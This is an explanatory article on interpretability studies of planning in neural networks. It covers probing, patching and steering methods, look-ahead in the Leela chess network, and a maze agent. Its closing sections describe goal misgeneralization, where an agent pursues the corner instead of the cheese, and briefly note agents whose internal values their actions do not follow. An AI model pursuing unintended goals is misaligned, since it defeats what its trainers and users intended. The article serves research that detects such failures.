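# Planning and goals inside neural networks: does it matter whether the output is an action or text?

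## What counts as a plan or a goal inside a network

Interpretability research studies what the numbers inside trained neural networks represent. To look for planning, researchers have examined networks that play chess, find their way through mazes or write rhyming verse. They check whether the network represents a future step or a target state before it produces the output that leads there. Some of these networks choose actions that a game or simulator carries out, while others produce text for a person to read. Does a system that only writes plans and never acts still compute towards goals internally?

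The question comes up because of proposals to build advanced AI as a set of bounded services. Each system would take a request, return a plan or a design, and stop, leaving people to decide what to do with the result. Critics reply that writing a good plan for reaching a goal may require many of the same internal mechanisms as pursuing the goal. Experiments can test some of the claims both sides make about what happens inside a network.

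### One forward pass

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. One run from input to output is a forward pass, and every number the network computes during it is an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token position has a vector called the residual stream. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its result to it. After the last layer, a small final part called the output head turns the vector into scores.

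Suppose a toy transformer has two layers and a residual stream of two numbers at each position, and its input is "The Colosseum is in". At the last position, the residual stream starts at (1, 0). The first layer adds (0, 2), which gives (1, 2). The second adds (1, 1), which gives (2, 3). The output head uses the first number as the score for "Paris" and the second as the score for "Rome". To get probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so "Rome" gets e³/(e² + e³), or about 73%. Real models have thousands of numbers at each position, dozens of layers and a score for every token in the vocabulary.

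If we relabel the two scores "left" and "right", the same calculation gives an agent's policy, the probabilities of its possible next moves. Many agents also output a value, which estimates the reward still to come.

### Three questions about the output channel

A system's output channel is the form its result takes, either an executed action or text that someone reads. The question of whether planning depends on the output channel combines three comparisons.

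In a change of use, the same network receives the same input, but in one case a machine executes the output and in the other a person reads it as advice. This can't affect a single forward pass, which is over before the output is used. The toy network's final vector is (2, 3) whether somebody prints the word, moves a robot or throws the result away, and any plan or goal in the activations is there in all of these cases. Differences can arise only afterwards, because an executed move changes the board and the changed board becomes the next input, so the two cases then run on different inputs.

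Asking a network for a written plan instead of its next action changes the prompt but not the weights (the numbers fixed by training). The activations can therefore change too, starting at the first layer. To learn whether a representation of the goal stays the same, researchers would have to find it under one prompt, then check whether it is present and plays the same role under the other.

Changing the training target produces two different networks, one trained to act and one trained to produce text, and either may contain mechanisms that the other lacks. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) offers a hypothesis about why this could matter. In ordinary language-model training, the network predicts each token of an existing text, and the true token is then added to the input whatever the prediction was. The text therefore supplies the preparation for a later word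 even if the network failed to prepare for it. When a network is instead trained by reward on its own outputs, it must continue from what it produced, so poor preparation can lower its reward. This may put more pressure on it to plan. The paper does not test this hypothesis.

Evidence about one comparison does not apply to the others. The point about use is true of every network, including those without goals, so it is not evidence that a text-trained network has goals. Planning in a chess-playing network is not evidence about a network that never had to play chess. Even if an acting network and a writing network both plan, a single network might plan under one prompt and not under another.

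### Two definitions of planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in which one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The agent was trained by reward (reinforcement learning) and is model-free, meaning that nobody gave it an explicit simulator of the puzzle. Planning in this field is usually defined as requiring such a simulator. The game-playing system MuZero, for example, runs a tree search over a learned model of its environment. That definition would exclude the Sokoban agent whatever happened inside its network, so Bush and colleagues loosened it. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and say an agent plans if it forms such plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when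 it acts. The agent can predict the consequences by any method.

They test each requirement separately. To test whether the agent forms plans, they look for activations that represent future actions or their effects, such as the direction in which a box will next leave a given square. For evaluation, they look for cases where the agent drops or repairs a bad plan. For influence, they alter the activations and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. The test for evaluation is the weakest because it relies on judging from a series of decoded plans that a revision was an improvement. A network could in principle swap one route for another by a rule that involves no prediction.

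Hanna and Ameisen needed a definition for models that write. They study what they call latent planning, which means planning that a model does not spell out in its text, in the Qwen-3 family of language models. Given an input of n tokens, the model must have an internal representation of some token or concept t that meets two conditions:

- forward planning: the representation causes the model to output t at a later position n + k, where k is greater than 1;
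- backward planning: the representation also causes the model to output a context into which t fits.

Their simplest case is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which continues naturally with "an accountant". The forward condition holds if a representation of "accountant" is already active at "is" and causes the model to write that word two tokens later. The backward condition holds if the representation also makes the model favour "an" over "a" as the next word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as early as the word "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would probably still write "is". If so, the representation meets the forward condition but not the backward one.

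Hanna and Ameisen's conditions do not require evaluation. A model would meet them if it settled on the first rhyme to become active and shaped the line to fit it, without comparing two candidates. However, an agent that followed the first route to become active would fail Bush and colleagues' second requirement. The definitions overlap most closely in backward planning and the requirement of influence, since in both a later step shapes an earlier output. "Planning" in a language model and "planning" in a Sokoban agent can therefore be different findings, and comparing them requires checking which requirements each experiment tested.

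### Goals, look-ahead and search

An agent at the entrance of a maze with cheese in one corner has a goal representation if some of its activations mark that corner as the target, and if changing them to mark another corner sends the agent there. It may use this goal at every move without representing any step beyond the next, for example by following the rule "step in whichever open direction brings the marked corner nearer". Hanna and Ameisen complain that most earlier work on planning in language models looked for evidence of a goal but not for reasoning towards it.

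Look-ahead means that the network represents future steps and uses them to choose the present one. In the maze, the activations at the first junction would represent the turn due at the second, and that representation would affect the agent's choice at the first. The agent can do this with one familiar route, without weighing it against another. Bush and colleagues also distinguish look-ahead from planning when they say that an earlier study of a chess network found evidence of look-ahead but did not investigate a wider capacity to plan.

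Search is a procedure that generates candidate continuations and works through them forward from the present state, backward from the target, or both. Classical AI treated planning as a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal state. Search can also sit outside the network. AlphaZero, a program for board games, has a hand-written search algorithm that calls the network repeatedly, so we can infer little from the program's strength about what happens in one forward pass. The interpretability studies investigate whether anything like search, or planning more broadly, takes place within the network.

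### Reading information out: probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, saves the activations of one layer, and trains the classifier on them to predict a known property, such as the square the agent later moved to. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations, so it has little capacity to compute the property itself.

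Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that a probe's score, such as 87.8, means little without a comparison. One comparison is a network with random weights, where probes do surprisingly well because random features still carry information about the input. Another is a control task, in which the same kind of probe is trained on randomly assigned labels; a probe that does well there is memorising. Bush and colleagues trained baseline probes on the raw puzzle board to measure how much of the agent's future a probe could predict without the agent's activations.

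A probe that survives these checks shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference with a hypothetical model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future numbers from its current activations, because the current number determines all the later ones. But the model needs only a rule for adding two, and has no plan for the later numbers.

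The same gap appeared in an experiment with real models. Dong and colleagues (2025) had trained probes to predict features of a language model's coming answer and had taken their success as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen tried this with children's stories. They gave each model a first sentence, asked for a second one that introduced a new animal, and trained a probe to predict the animal from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. With four animals to choose from, the probe for Llama-3-8B reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in all layers but the first (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). They then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the probe had found what decides the animal, the new animal should have appeared. It did so in fewer than 10%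 of cases in every model tested, and usually the animal did not change at all. Hanna and Ameisen allow that several representations might have to change together, at other positions too, but the probe scores alone would still have given a reader the wrong idea.

### Taking something away: ablation and log odds

Ablation sets chosen activations or connections to zero and measures what is lost. If we delete what the first layer added in the toy network, and assume the second layer's contribution doesn't change, the final vector becomes (2, 1) instead of (2, 3), and the probability of "Rome" falls from 73% to 27%.

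Researchers often report such effects in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the output in question. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 73% has log odds of about 1, and 27% about −1, so the ablation lowered the log odds by 2. Log odds are useful because the same change in a network's scores can change a probability by very different amounts, depending on where it starts. A drop of 2 lowers a probability of 50% to 12%, but lowers one of 99% only to 93%. In both cases the odds fall to a little under a seventh of their original value.

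An ablation that destroys a behaviour shows that the behaviour relied on the ablated activations, but not what it used them for. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that activations at "The Colosseum is in" carry many pieces of information at once: the sentence is in English, it is about the Colosseum, and it states a fact about a place. Zeroing an activation does damage if the behaviour depends on any of these. Zero is also an arbitrary value that the activation might never take by itself, so some researchers insert an average instead. Ablation can also make an important component look minor, because some networks contain backup components that take over when the usual one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss.

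### Swapping activations: patching

Activation patching replaces chosen activations with those from another input, which makes the test more precise. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one layer's activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so any effect must come from activations that depend on the landmark. If the saved run had used an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the patch would have located activations that depend on the prompt's language instead. To test for a goal, the natural pair is two situations that differ only in the target's position.

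The direction of the swap matters too. Copying activations from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Replacing them with activations from the run without the behaviour tests whether they are necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two components, A and B. If the output needs both, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not bring it back. If either one is enough, restoring A alone works, but corrupting A alone has no effect. An experimenter who patches in only one direction can therefore miss a component. A patching result also holds only for the kinds of prompt tested. Even within the same task, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and ways of corrupting the input could lead to different conclusions.

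A more basic worry is that patching can put a network into a state it would never reach on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a small proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's natural activations for some category fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, so that (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural points. A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other produces (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. This is harmless if the later layers ignore the excess, but it can also activate a pathway that is normally inactive and happens to produce the answer the researcher expected.

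Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied how often interventions succeed through such silent pathways. They planted the pathways in four language models, so that they knew which interventions had succeeded through them. The problem was worst for methods that train a search for the most effective direction to patch. On a pronoun task, 81 to 100% of that search's successes drew most of their effect from planted pathways, at least where the pathways drove individual units outside their normal range. Among unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models relied on abnormal activity in individual units, though one restricted form of the search reached about 30% on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B. These checks can miss a pathway whose units all stay within their usual range, so the low figures are only partly reassuring.

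### Pushing behaviour in a chosen direction: steering

Steering adds a vector to the activations to change behaviour in a predicted way. Bush and colleagues take the vector that their probe uses to detect "a box will leave this square to the right", add it to the agent's activations at that square, and check whether the agent pushes the box to the right. They also try vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. A successful steering experiment is stronger evidence of a plan or goal than a successful ablation, because almost any damage can make an agent fail, but few changes will make it solve the same puzzle by a different route that the experimenter specified in advance.

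Steering cannot establish that the added vector is how the network itself represents a plan or goal. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that many geometrically different vectors can produce the same behaviour. Experiments therefore need comparison vectors of equal size, and the intended vector does not always have a larger effect than they do. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the vector meant to evoke a certain task had a normalised effect of 0.824 in a Llama model, while none of four comparison vectors got above 0.085. In a Qwen model, the intended vector scored 0.544 and three of the comparison vectors scored between 0.612 and 0.665. The direction that is easiest to read is also not always the one that most affects behaviour. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026)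 reports that the direction from which a probe could best read a model's tool use suppressed it far less than a vector obtained by simple averaging.

A failure to steer is also hard to interpret. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a model can represent a concept in a non-linear form. A more flexible probe can read this form, but the usual steering vector, the difference between two averages, does not capture it. An agent that keeps heading for the cheese after someone adds a vector for another corner may therefore still have a goal representation, but one that adding a single vector cannot change.

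## A chess network that looks ahead, and sometimes plays another move

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search algorithm. Together they make it the strongest neural chess engine. The network can also play without search, choosing each move in a single forward pass. A bot that ran a slightly smaller version of the network without search reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best human players. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked how the network plays this well without search. A person can find a winning sacrifice by working out that the opponent must capture and that mate follows, or can play it because similar sacrifices won in similar positions. Both methods produce the same move, so finding out which one the network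 uses requires examining its activations.

### From a board to a move

Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has one position for each of the board's 64 squares, whereas a language model has one for each token. Information passes between squares through attention heads, 24 in each layer and 360 in all. For every board, each head computes a 64-by-64 table of weights. The weight in row g6 and column h4, for example, sets how much the head copies from h4 to g6.

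A chess move has a source square, where the piece starts, and a target square, where it lands. After the last layer, the policy head computes two vectors for each square, one for when it is the source and one for when it is the target. To score a move, the head multiplies the matching entries of the source square's source vector and the target square's target vector, then adds the products. If d4 had the source vector (2, 1) and h4 the target vector (1, 3), a rook move from d4 to h4 would score 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. The head then discards illegal moves and turns the remaining scores into probabilities, as the toy network did with "Paris" and "Rome".

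The score of the next move therefore depends on the final activations at only two squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that information about later moves might also be stored at the squares those moves involve.

In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and delivers checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a separate move, so the knight's move is the first, the capture the second and the rook's the third. The sacrifice only makes sense because the rook can deliver checkmate on h4 two moves later. If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect the probability it gives to the knight move.

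### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Many chess positions have a good move that a simple rule of thumb would find. To filter these out, Jenner and colleagues used a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 parameters. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10% and the full network gave each at least 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. This left 22,500 puzzles.

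They also needed a second version of each board to patch from. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred boards, each with one small change, such as an added pawn, a missing pawn or a piece on a different square. They kept the changes that pushed the full network's probability for the winning move below 10% but barely affected the weak network, whose log odds could fall by at most 0.2. They then chose the one that altered the weak network's policy least. In the knight puzzle, the change was on h6, on the same file as h4. A crude rule of thumb would mostly miss such a change, so activations that respond to it are good candidates for look-ahead.

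This selection makes look-ahead easier to find, but we can't infer from the results how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. And because Leela solves every puzzle in the set, the experiments could not reveal cases in which it looks ahead correctly and then plays another move.

### What happens at h4

Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the original board and replaced the activations at one square, after one layer, with those from the altered board. In the knight puzzle, the early layers were most sensitive at h6, where the boards differ. In the late layers, g6 mattered most, as expected, because the policy head computes the knight move's score partly from the activations there. In the middle layers, the most important square was h4, which is still empty and is not the knight's destination.

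The same pattern held across the whole set. After layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the effect of patching other squares, excluding the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. The largest effect among the remaining 61 squares on each board averaged 0.55, which would take 50% down to about 37%.

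The target square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. In the knight puzzle, the pawn captures on g6, which is also the first move's target, so the two can't be told apart. But the effect was also missing in puzzles where the two squares differ. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation.

If the network uses information at h4 to choose a move to g6, some part of it must move that information to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn, and head 12 in layer 12, which they call L12H12, stood out. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of the 4,096 weights in its table was the one for copying information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In the knight puzzle, those squares are h4 and g6.

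They then set that weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights had a much smaller effect, even though it disturbs the head far more, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. The effect of one weight is striking because the network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each board. In most of the puzzles, though, the effect was smaller than 1.5, so the network can't depend only on L12H12 to find the correct move.

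### The consequences of a later move

A representation of the rook on h4 is useful only if the network can also work out what the rook does there. Some of Leela's attention heads have weights that resemble the legal moves of one type of piece. Jenner and colleagues inspected them and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. A rook head mostly connects squares on the same rank or file, so it could show which squares a rook on h4 would attack.

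To test this, they cut the flow of information out of the third move's target square, but only in the heads that match the piece making that move. In the knight puzzle, they would cut the flow out of h4 in the rook heads. They left the connection to the piece's starting square (here d4) intact so that the network could still represent the move. They used only puzzles whose line continues beyond the third move, so that the network still had later moves to work out.

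In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the same connections in heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect. This is the best evidence in the study that the network computes what a later move would achieve. It does not show how the network does this, and Jenner and colleagues say that these heads probably have many simpler functions too.

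### Reading out the third move

Their last experiment used a probe. For the knight puzzle, the probe takes g6 as given, since this can be read from the policy, and scores each square y as a possible target for the third move:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_g6) + c

Here h_y and h_g6 are the residual streams at the two squares, U and V are learned matrices, and c is a learned constant. The formula mirrors how L12H12 computes its own weights. After layer 12, the probe picked the correct square in 92% of held-out puzzles, compared with 15% for a randomly initialised copy of Leela.

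The probe is therefore not computing the third move by itself. But the trained network might make h4 easy to pick out for some other reason, such as that a rook could give check there. Only the patching and ablation results connect the information at h4 to the choice of the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues list several limits. They can't describe the algorithm exactly. They followed one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. They chose unusually complex positions, and chess may reward look-ahead more than other tasks do.

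According to the paper's appendix, the opponent captures on the square the solver has just moved to in 83% of the selected puzzles, as in the knight puzzle, compared with 47% of the original collection. The effects are much weaker in the other 17%, where removing the single weight in L12H12 had less effect than removing the other 4,095. Most of what we know about this head therefore concerns lines that begin with a sacrifice.

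### Longer lines and competing lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined this dependence on the position more closely. He sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. The knight puzzle belongs to group 112, because its first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In group 123, all three targets are different. L12H12 mattered most in group 112, and no head had a strong effect in groups 122 and 123. L12H12 was also more important in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17 was more active in longer lines without a mate.

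Cruz also studied longer lines. The target of the fifth move strongly affected the choice of the first move when the opponent had twice captured the piece that the solver had just moved (group 11223). It had almost no effect when the opponent's second reply went to a new square and the solver captured there on the fifth move (group 11233). Patching the target of the seventh move had a small effect, and a probe could read that square only slightly better from Leela than from a random network. Cruz takes seven moves, four by the solver and three by the opponent, to be near the network's limit. Leela has to work out the whole line within its 15 layers.

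L12H12 often carried information from the fifth move's target as well as the third's. It seemed to respond to a pattern in which a piece lands, the opponent captures it and the next move goes elsewhere, however far into the line this happened. Cruz sees this as a general mechanism. But a mechanism that responds to a recurring pattern of squares could also be elaborate pattern matching, and he says he cannot tell whether the network really plans.

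He then tested whether the network considers more than one line. This required positions where Leela gave similar probabilities to two first moves, A and B, and strongly favored one continuation after each, and where the two lines used different squares. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles qualified. Patching the third-move square of line B often raised the probability of A, and patching that of line A often raised the probability of B.

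This suggests that both lines are represented at once and that each supports its own first move. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because a policy's probabilities always add up to 100%. Suppose A and B have 45% each and all other moves share 10%. If a patch cuts B's weight to a third, A rises to 64% even though its own weight hasn't changed. L12H12 also seemed to treat the two lines separately. Leela may therefore score each line independently, with the scores affecting each other only in the final conversion into probabilities. Whether that meets Bush and colleagues' requirement that an agent evaluate its plans depends on whether the scores reflect predicted consequences. The piece-movement heads suggest that they do, at least in part.

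Cruz composed a position with two different mates. Leela's top move led to neither, but he noticed that L12H12 gave its highest, though still weak, weights to the squares of the two mating lines.

### Solutions that disappear

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek looked for such cases systematically in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026). They studied the same network, though they put its size at about 95 million parameters. Their main tool was the logit lens, which extracts a prediction from an intermediate layer. To see Leela's policy after layer 9, for example, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and applied the policy head to what was left.

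In a tournament between policies read out after different layers, playing strength rose steadily with depth. The policy had a rating of 609 after layer 0, 1082 after layer 10 and 1670 after layer 13, the second-to-last layer. The complete network was rated 2268. The preferred move, however, often changed between layers.

One example uses the same idea as the knight puzzle with the colours reversed. Black sacrifices a knight on g3, a pawn takes it, and a rook gives mate on h6. After layer 9, the move with the highest probability was a queen check that loses the queen. After layer 12, it was the rook move to h6, the right third move played too early. The sacrifice had a probability of 49% after layer 13 and 88% at the output.

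In other puzzles, the correct move ranked first in some middle layer and then dropped from first place. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using Jenner and colleagues' filters, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They also checked that the network gave each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the moves before it had been played. Forgetting also occurred in all the other Leela networks they examined.

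In one forgotten puzzle, the player to move can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. The policy gave this capture a probability of 88% after layer 12, 31% after layer 13 and 6% at the output. The top move at the output was a quiet queen retreat to c8, which rose from under 0.1% after layer 12 to 37%. This example is typical of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% of which have a solution involving a sacrifice. In 68.3% of them, the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution.

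### Is the look-ahead still there?

The network can reach the correct move in a middle layer without looking ahead. After layer 0, the capture on f1 was already the top move, with 46%, and the other leading moves were also captures by the queen. At that depth the network may simply have favoured captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles.

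The results were similar. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers. Removing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. In the queen puzzle, it cut the capture's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe found the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles and 90% of solved ones. The look-ahead still raised the probability of the correct move, even though another move ended up with a higher probability.

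It is less clear how much of the earlier success was due to look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues examined the forgotten puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Removing the weight in L12H12 displaced the correct move in 29.9% of them. In the rest, other routes or simpler preferences were enough to keep it there. The experiments support Sandmann and colleagues' claim that the look-ahead mechanism "operates normally" in forgotten puzzles, but they do not show that look-ahead produced every solution that later disappeared.

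### A late turn towards caution

The replacement moves led Sandmann and colleagues to suspect that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in positions that require a sacrifice. To measure this, they used terms such as king safety from an older version of the chess program Stockfish. For each layer, they calculated the average change in a term over all legal moves, weighted by the layer's policy. If a layer gives 70% probability to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 20, the average is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

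They then steered the network the other way. For each term, they computed the direction in the activations that most increases the final policy's preference for it, and added a vector along that direction or against it. Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats after layer 13 worked best. They chose the vector's strength on a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, then used the same strength on the forgotten puzzles and recovered 71.7% of them. In the general collection, the steered network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that the network had solved before. Vectors in random directions had much less effect.

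This is good evidence that a preference for caution helps to displace the solutions, but it does not isolate a mechanism that does only this. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general collection that no layer had solved, so it did more than recover answers that earlier layers had found. It made sharp moves more likely, and these are often the solutions to puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by measuring how well each Stockfish term separates captures, checks and sacrifices from other moves. The terms that separated them better were also moderately better at recovering forgotten puzzles, but the terms for threats worked better than this alone would predict.

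This seriously complicates predicting behaviour from a mechanism. A researcher who found the look-ahead behind the capture on f1 might wrongly expect Leela to play it. Another who saw only the queen's retreat to c8 might wrongly conclude that the network had never found the mate. Similarly, the activations of some language-model agents represent values that their actions do not follow. To predict the output from one mechanism, we also need to know what else contributes to the score and how strongly.

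### Two heads on one body

Leela's 15 layers also feed a value head, which reads all 64 squares and outputs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head estimates a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy ranks highest.

The value head rates positions, so comparing two moves requires making each one on the board and running the network again. The 97.0% comes from these extra forward passes, so it doesn't show that the value head had already found the right move when the policy chose another. In the queen puzzle, the value head gave the starting position a 96.0% chance of being lost, so it was as wrong as the policy. It gave a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture and 0.3% after the retreat to c8. Once the capture has been made, the network has less of the solution left to find, and every layer starts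 from a new input.

The heads can disagree even within one forward pass because they can weight the same activations differently. For example, the shared layers might output two numbers, 3 for the strength of an attack and 2 for the danger to the player's own king. A value head that computes 3 − 0.5 × 2 gets +2 and rates the position as good. A policy head that scores the attacking move as 3 − 2 × 2 gets −1 and rejects it. Training doesn't force Leela's heads to agree, because the value head learns to predict the result of the game and the policy head learns to predict which moves a search will examine most.

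One head's output is therefore a poor guide to what the shared layers have computed, and so to whether the network contains a plan. The layers may contain information in favour of the capture even when the network gives it a low probability. The evidence that this information was present on the first pass comes from the logit lens and the experiments on L12H12, since the value head's rating of the next board does not show it.

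### The same policy as a move and as advice

When Leela runs without search, it can simply play the move with the highest probability. With search, the same probabilities serve as advice about which moves to explore. The search begins at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N_total / (1 + N)

P is the policy's probability for the move. N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N_total is the total for all moves in the position. Q is the move's average result so far, as estimated by the value head, where a win is +1 and a loss is −1. The factor c controls how much the search explores. The search therefore tries moves with a high P early, but each try shrinks that move's second term, so the choice gradually comes to depend mostly on Q. After enough tries, the engine plays the move it has tried most often.

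In the queen puzzle, the policy gives the retreat to c8 37% and the winning capture only 6%, so the search is likely to try the retreat first. But the value head scores the retreat at about −0.99, a predicted loss. When the search reaches the capture, the value is close to +1, and from then on the search keeps returning to it.

Sandmann and colleagues measured how much search this correction takes. In the table below, a node is one position the search examines. With a single node, the engine just plays the policy's top-ranked move. For the second row, they replaced the final policy with the one read after layer 13.

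| Forgotten puzzles in which the engine plays the correct move | 1 node | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy from the final layer | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Policy from layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

The final layer's policy is worse on these puzzles, so the search needs more nodes to solve them. The final layer helps on the solved puzzles, where the policy from layer 13 finds only 76.7% of the solutions with a single node.

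The search can also be used to check whether Leela's training target was wrong for the forgotten puzzles. During training, the policy head learned to match how often a search visited each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles with its original settings, an average of 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have favored the solution almost every time. They probably never did, and caution the network had learned from other positions carried over to them.

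Leela's developers trained this version of the network to imitate searches run by an earlier model and did not reward it for the moves it chose itself. A network can therefore learn to look ahead without having to continue from its own outputs, which Hanna and Ameisen suggest creates pressure to do so. But the searches had already looked ahead, so training on their results may have rewarded the network for doing the same in one pass, whereas text written by people does not include a search over possible continuations.

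Leela also shows that the same network output can lead to different moves depending on how the engine uses it. The first forward pass on a forgotten puzzle is the same whether the engine searches one node or 2,048. The engine plays the correct move in none of these puzzles when it acts directly on the policy, but in 99.1% of them when it uses the policy as a guide and checks it by searching. A chess player could use the same probabilities as a guide too, but would find the mate only by examining a move listed at 6%.

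## A maze agent whose target can be moved from inside

Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves inside a chess network, and other researchers have looked for the target inside a maze-solving network. Langosco, Koch and colleagues had trained this network for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), rewarding it for steering a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse often ignored it and ran towards the corner.

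Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases like this, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what it was trained for. Their definition requires that the agent earn little reward in the new situation and that its routes look more like those of an agent optimising some reward than those of a policy with no objective. Both conditions concern behaviour, so an agent can meet them regardless of what its activations represent.

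The problem arises because different targets can earn the same reward during training. In another version of the maze, the mouse earned a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line, so training left open whether colour or shape mattered. When Langosco and colleagues then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

More varied training helps. In CoinRun, a platform game, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and placing it at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the maze, agents kept using location as a shortcut until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a rebuilt version of the maze task, "Cheese in the Corner", to study training methods that might prevent the failure.

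### A network without memory

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks. They trained network n with the cheese placed at random within the top-right n × n squares. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies the network with n = 5. At each step, the network receives a 64 × 64 pixel picture of the maze and outputs probabilities for moving in each of four directions or standing still. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers but no memory, so its output depends only on the current picture.

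A convolutional layer arranges its activations in grids, called channels. It computes each value from a small patch of the previous layer's grids, so a spot in a channel corresponds roughly to a spot in the maze. A researcher can display a channel as a picture and check whether the activations stand out where the cheese is.

The size of the training region affects what the network learns. If the cheese is always on the corner square, running there earns the full reward, and the network trained that way never made a detour to reach cheese elsewhere. If the cheese can be anywhere in a 5 × 5 region, the mouse still has to find it after reaching that region. Training therefore rewards both heading for the corner and responding to the cheese, and in new mazes the network does both to some extent.

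### Cheese or corner?

Mini and colleagues looked at what they call the decision square, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. They ran the network in 10,000 mazes and set aside those without a decision square and those with cheese in the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes.

A statistical model (a logistic regression) that used only three distances correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese 82.4% of the time, which removes more than a third of the errors. The distances were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of them was larger. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, since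 accuracy fell to 75.9% without it.

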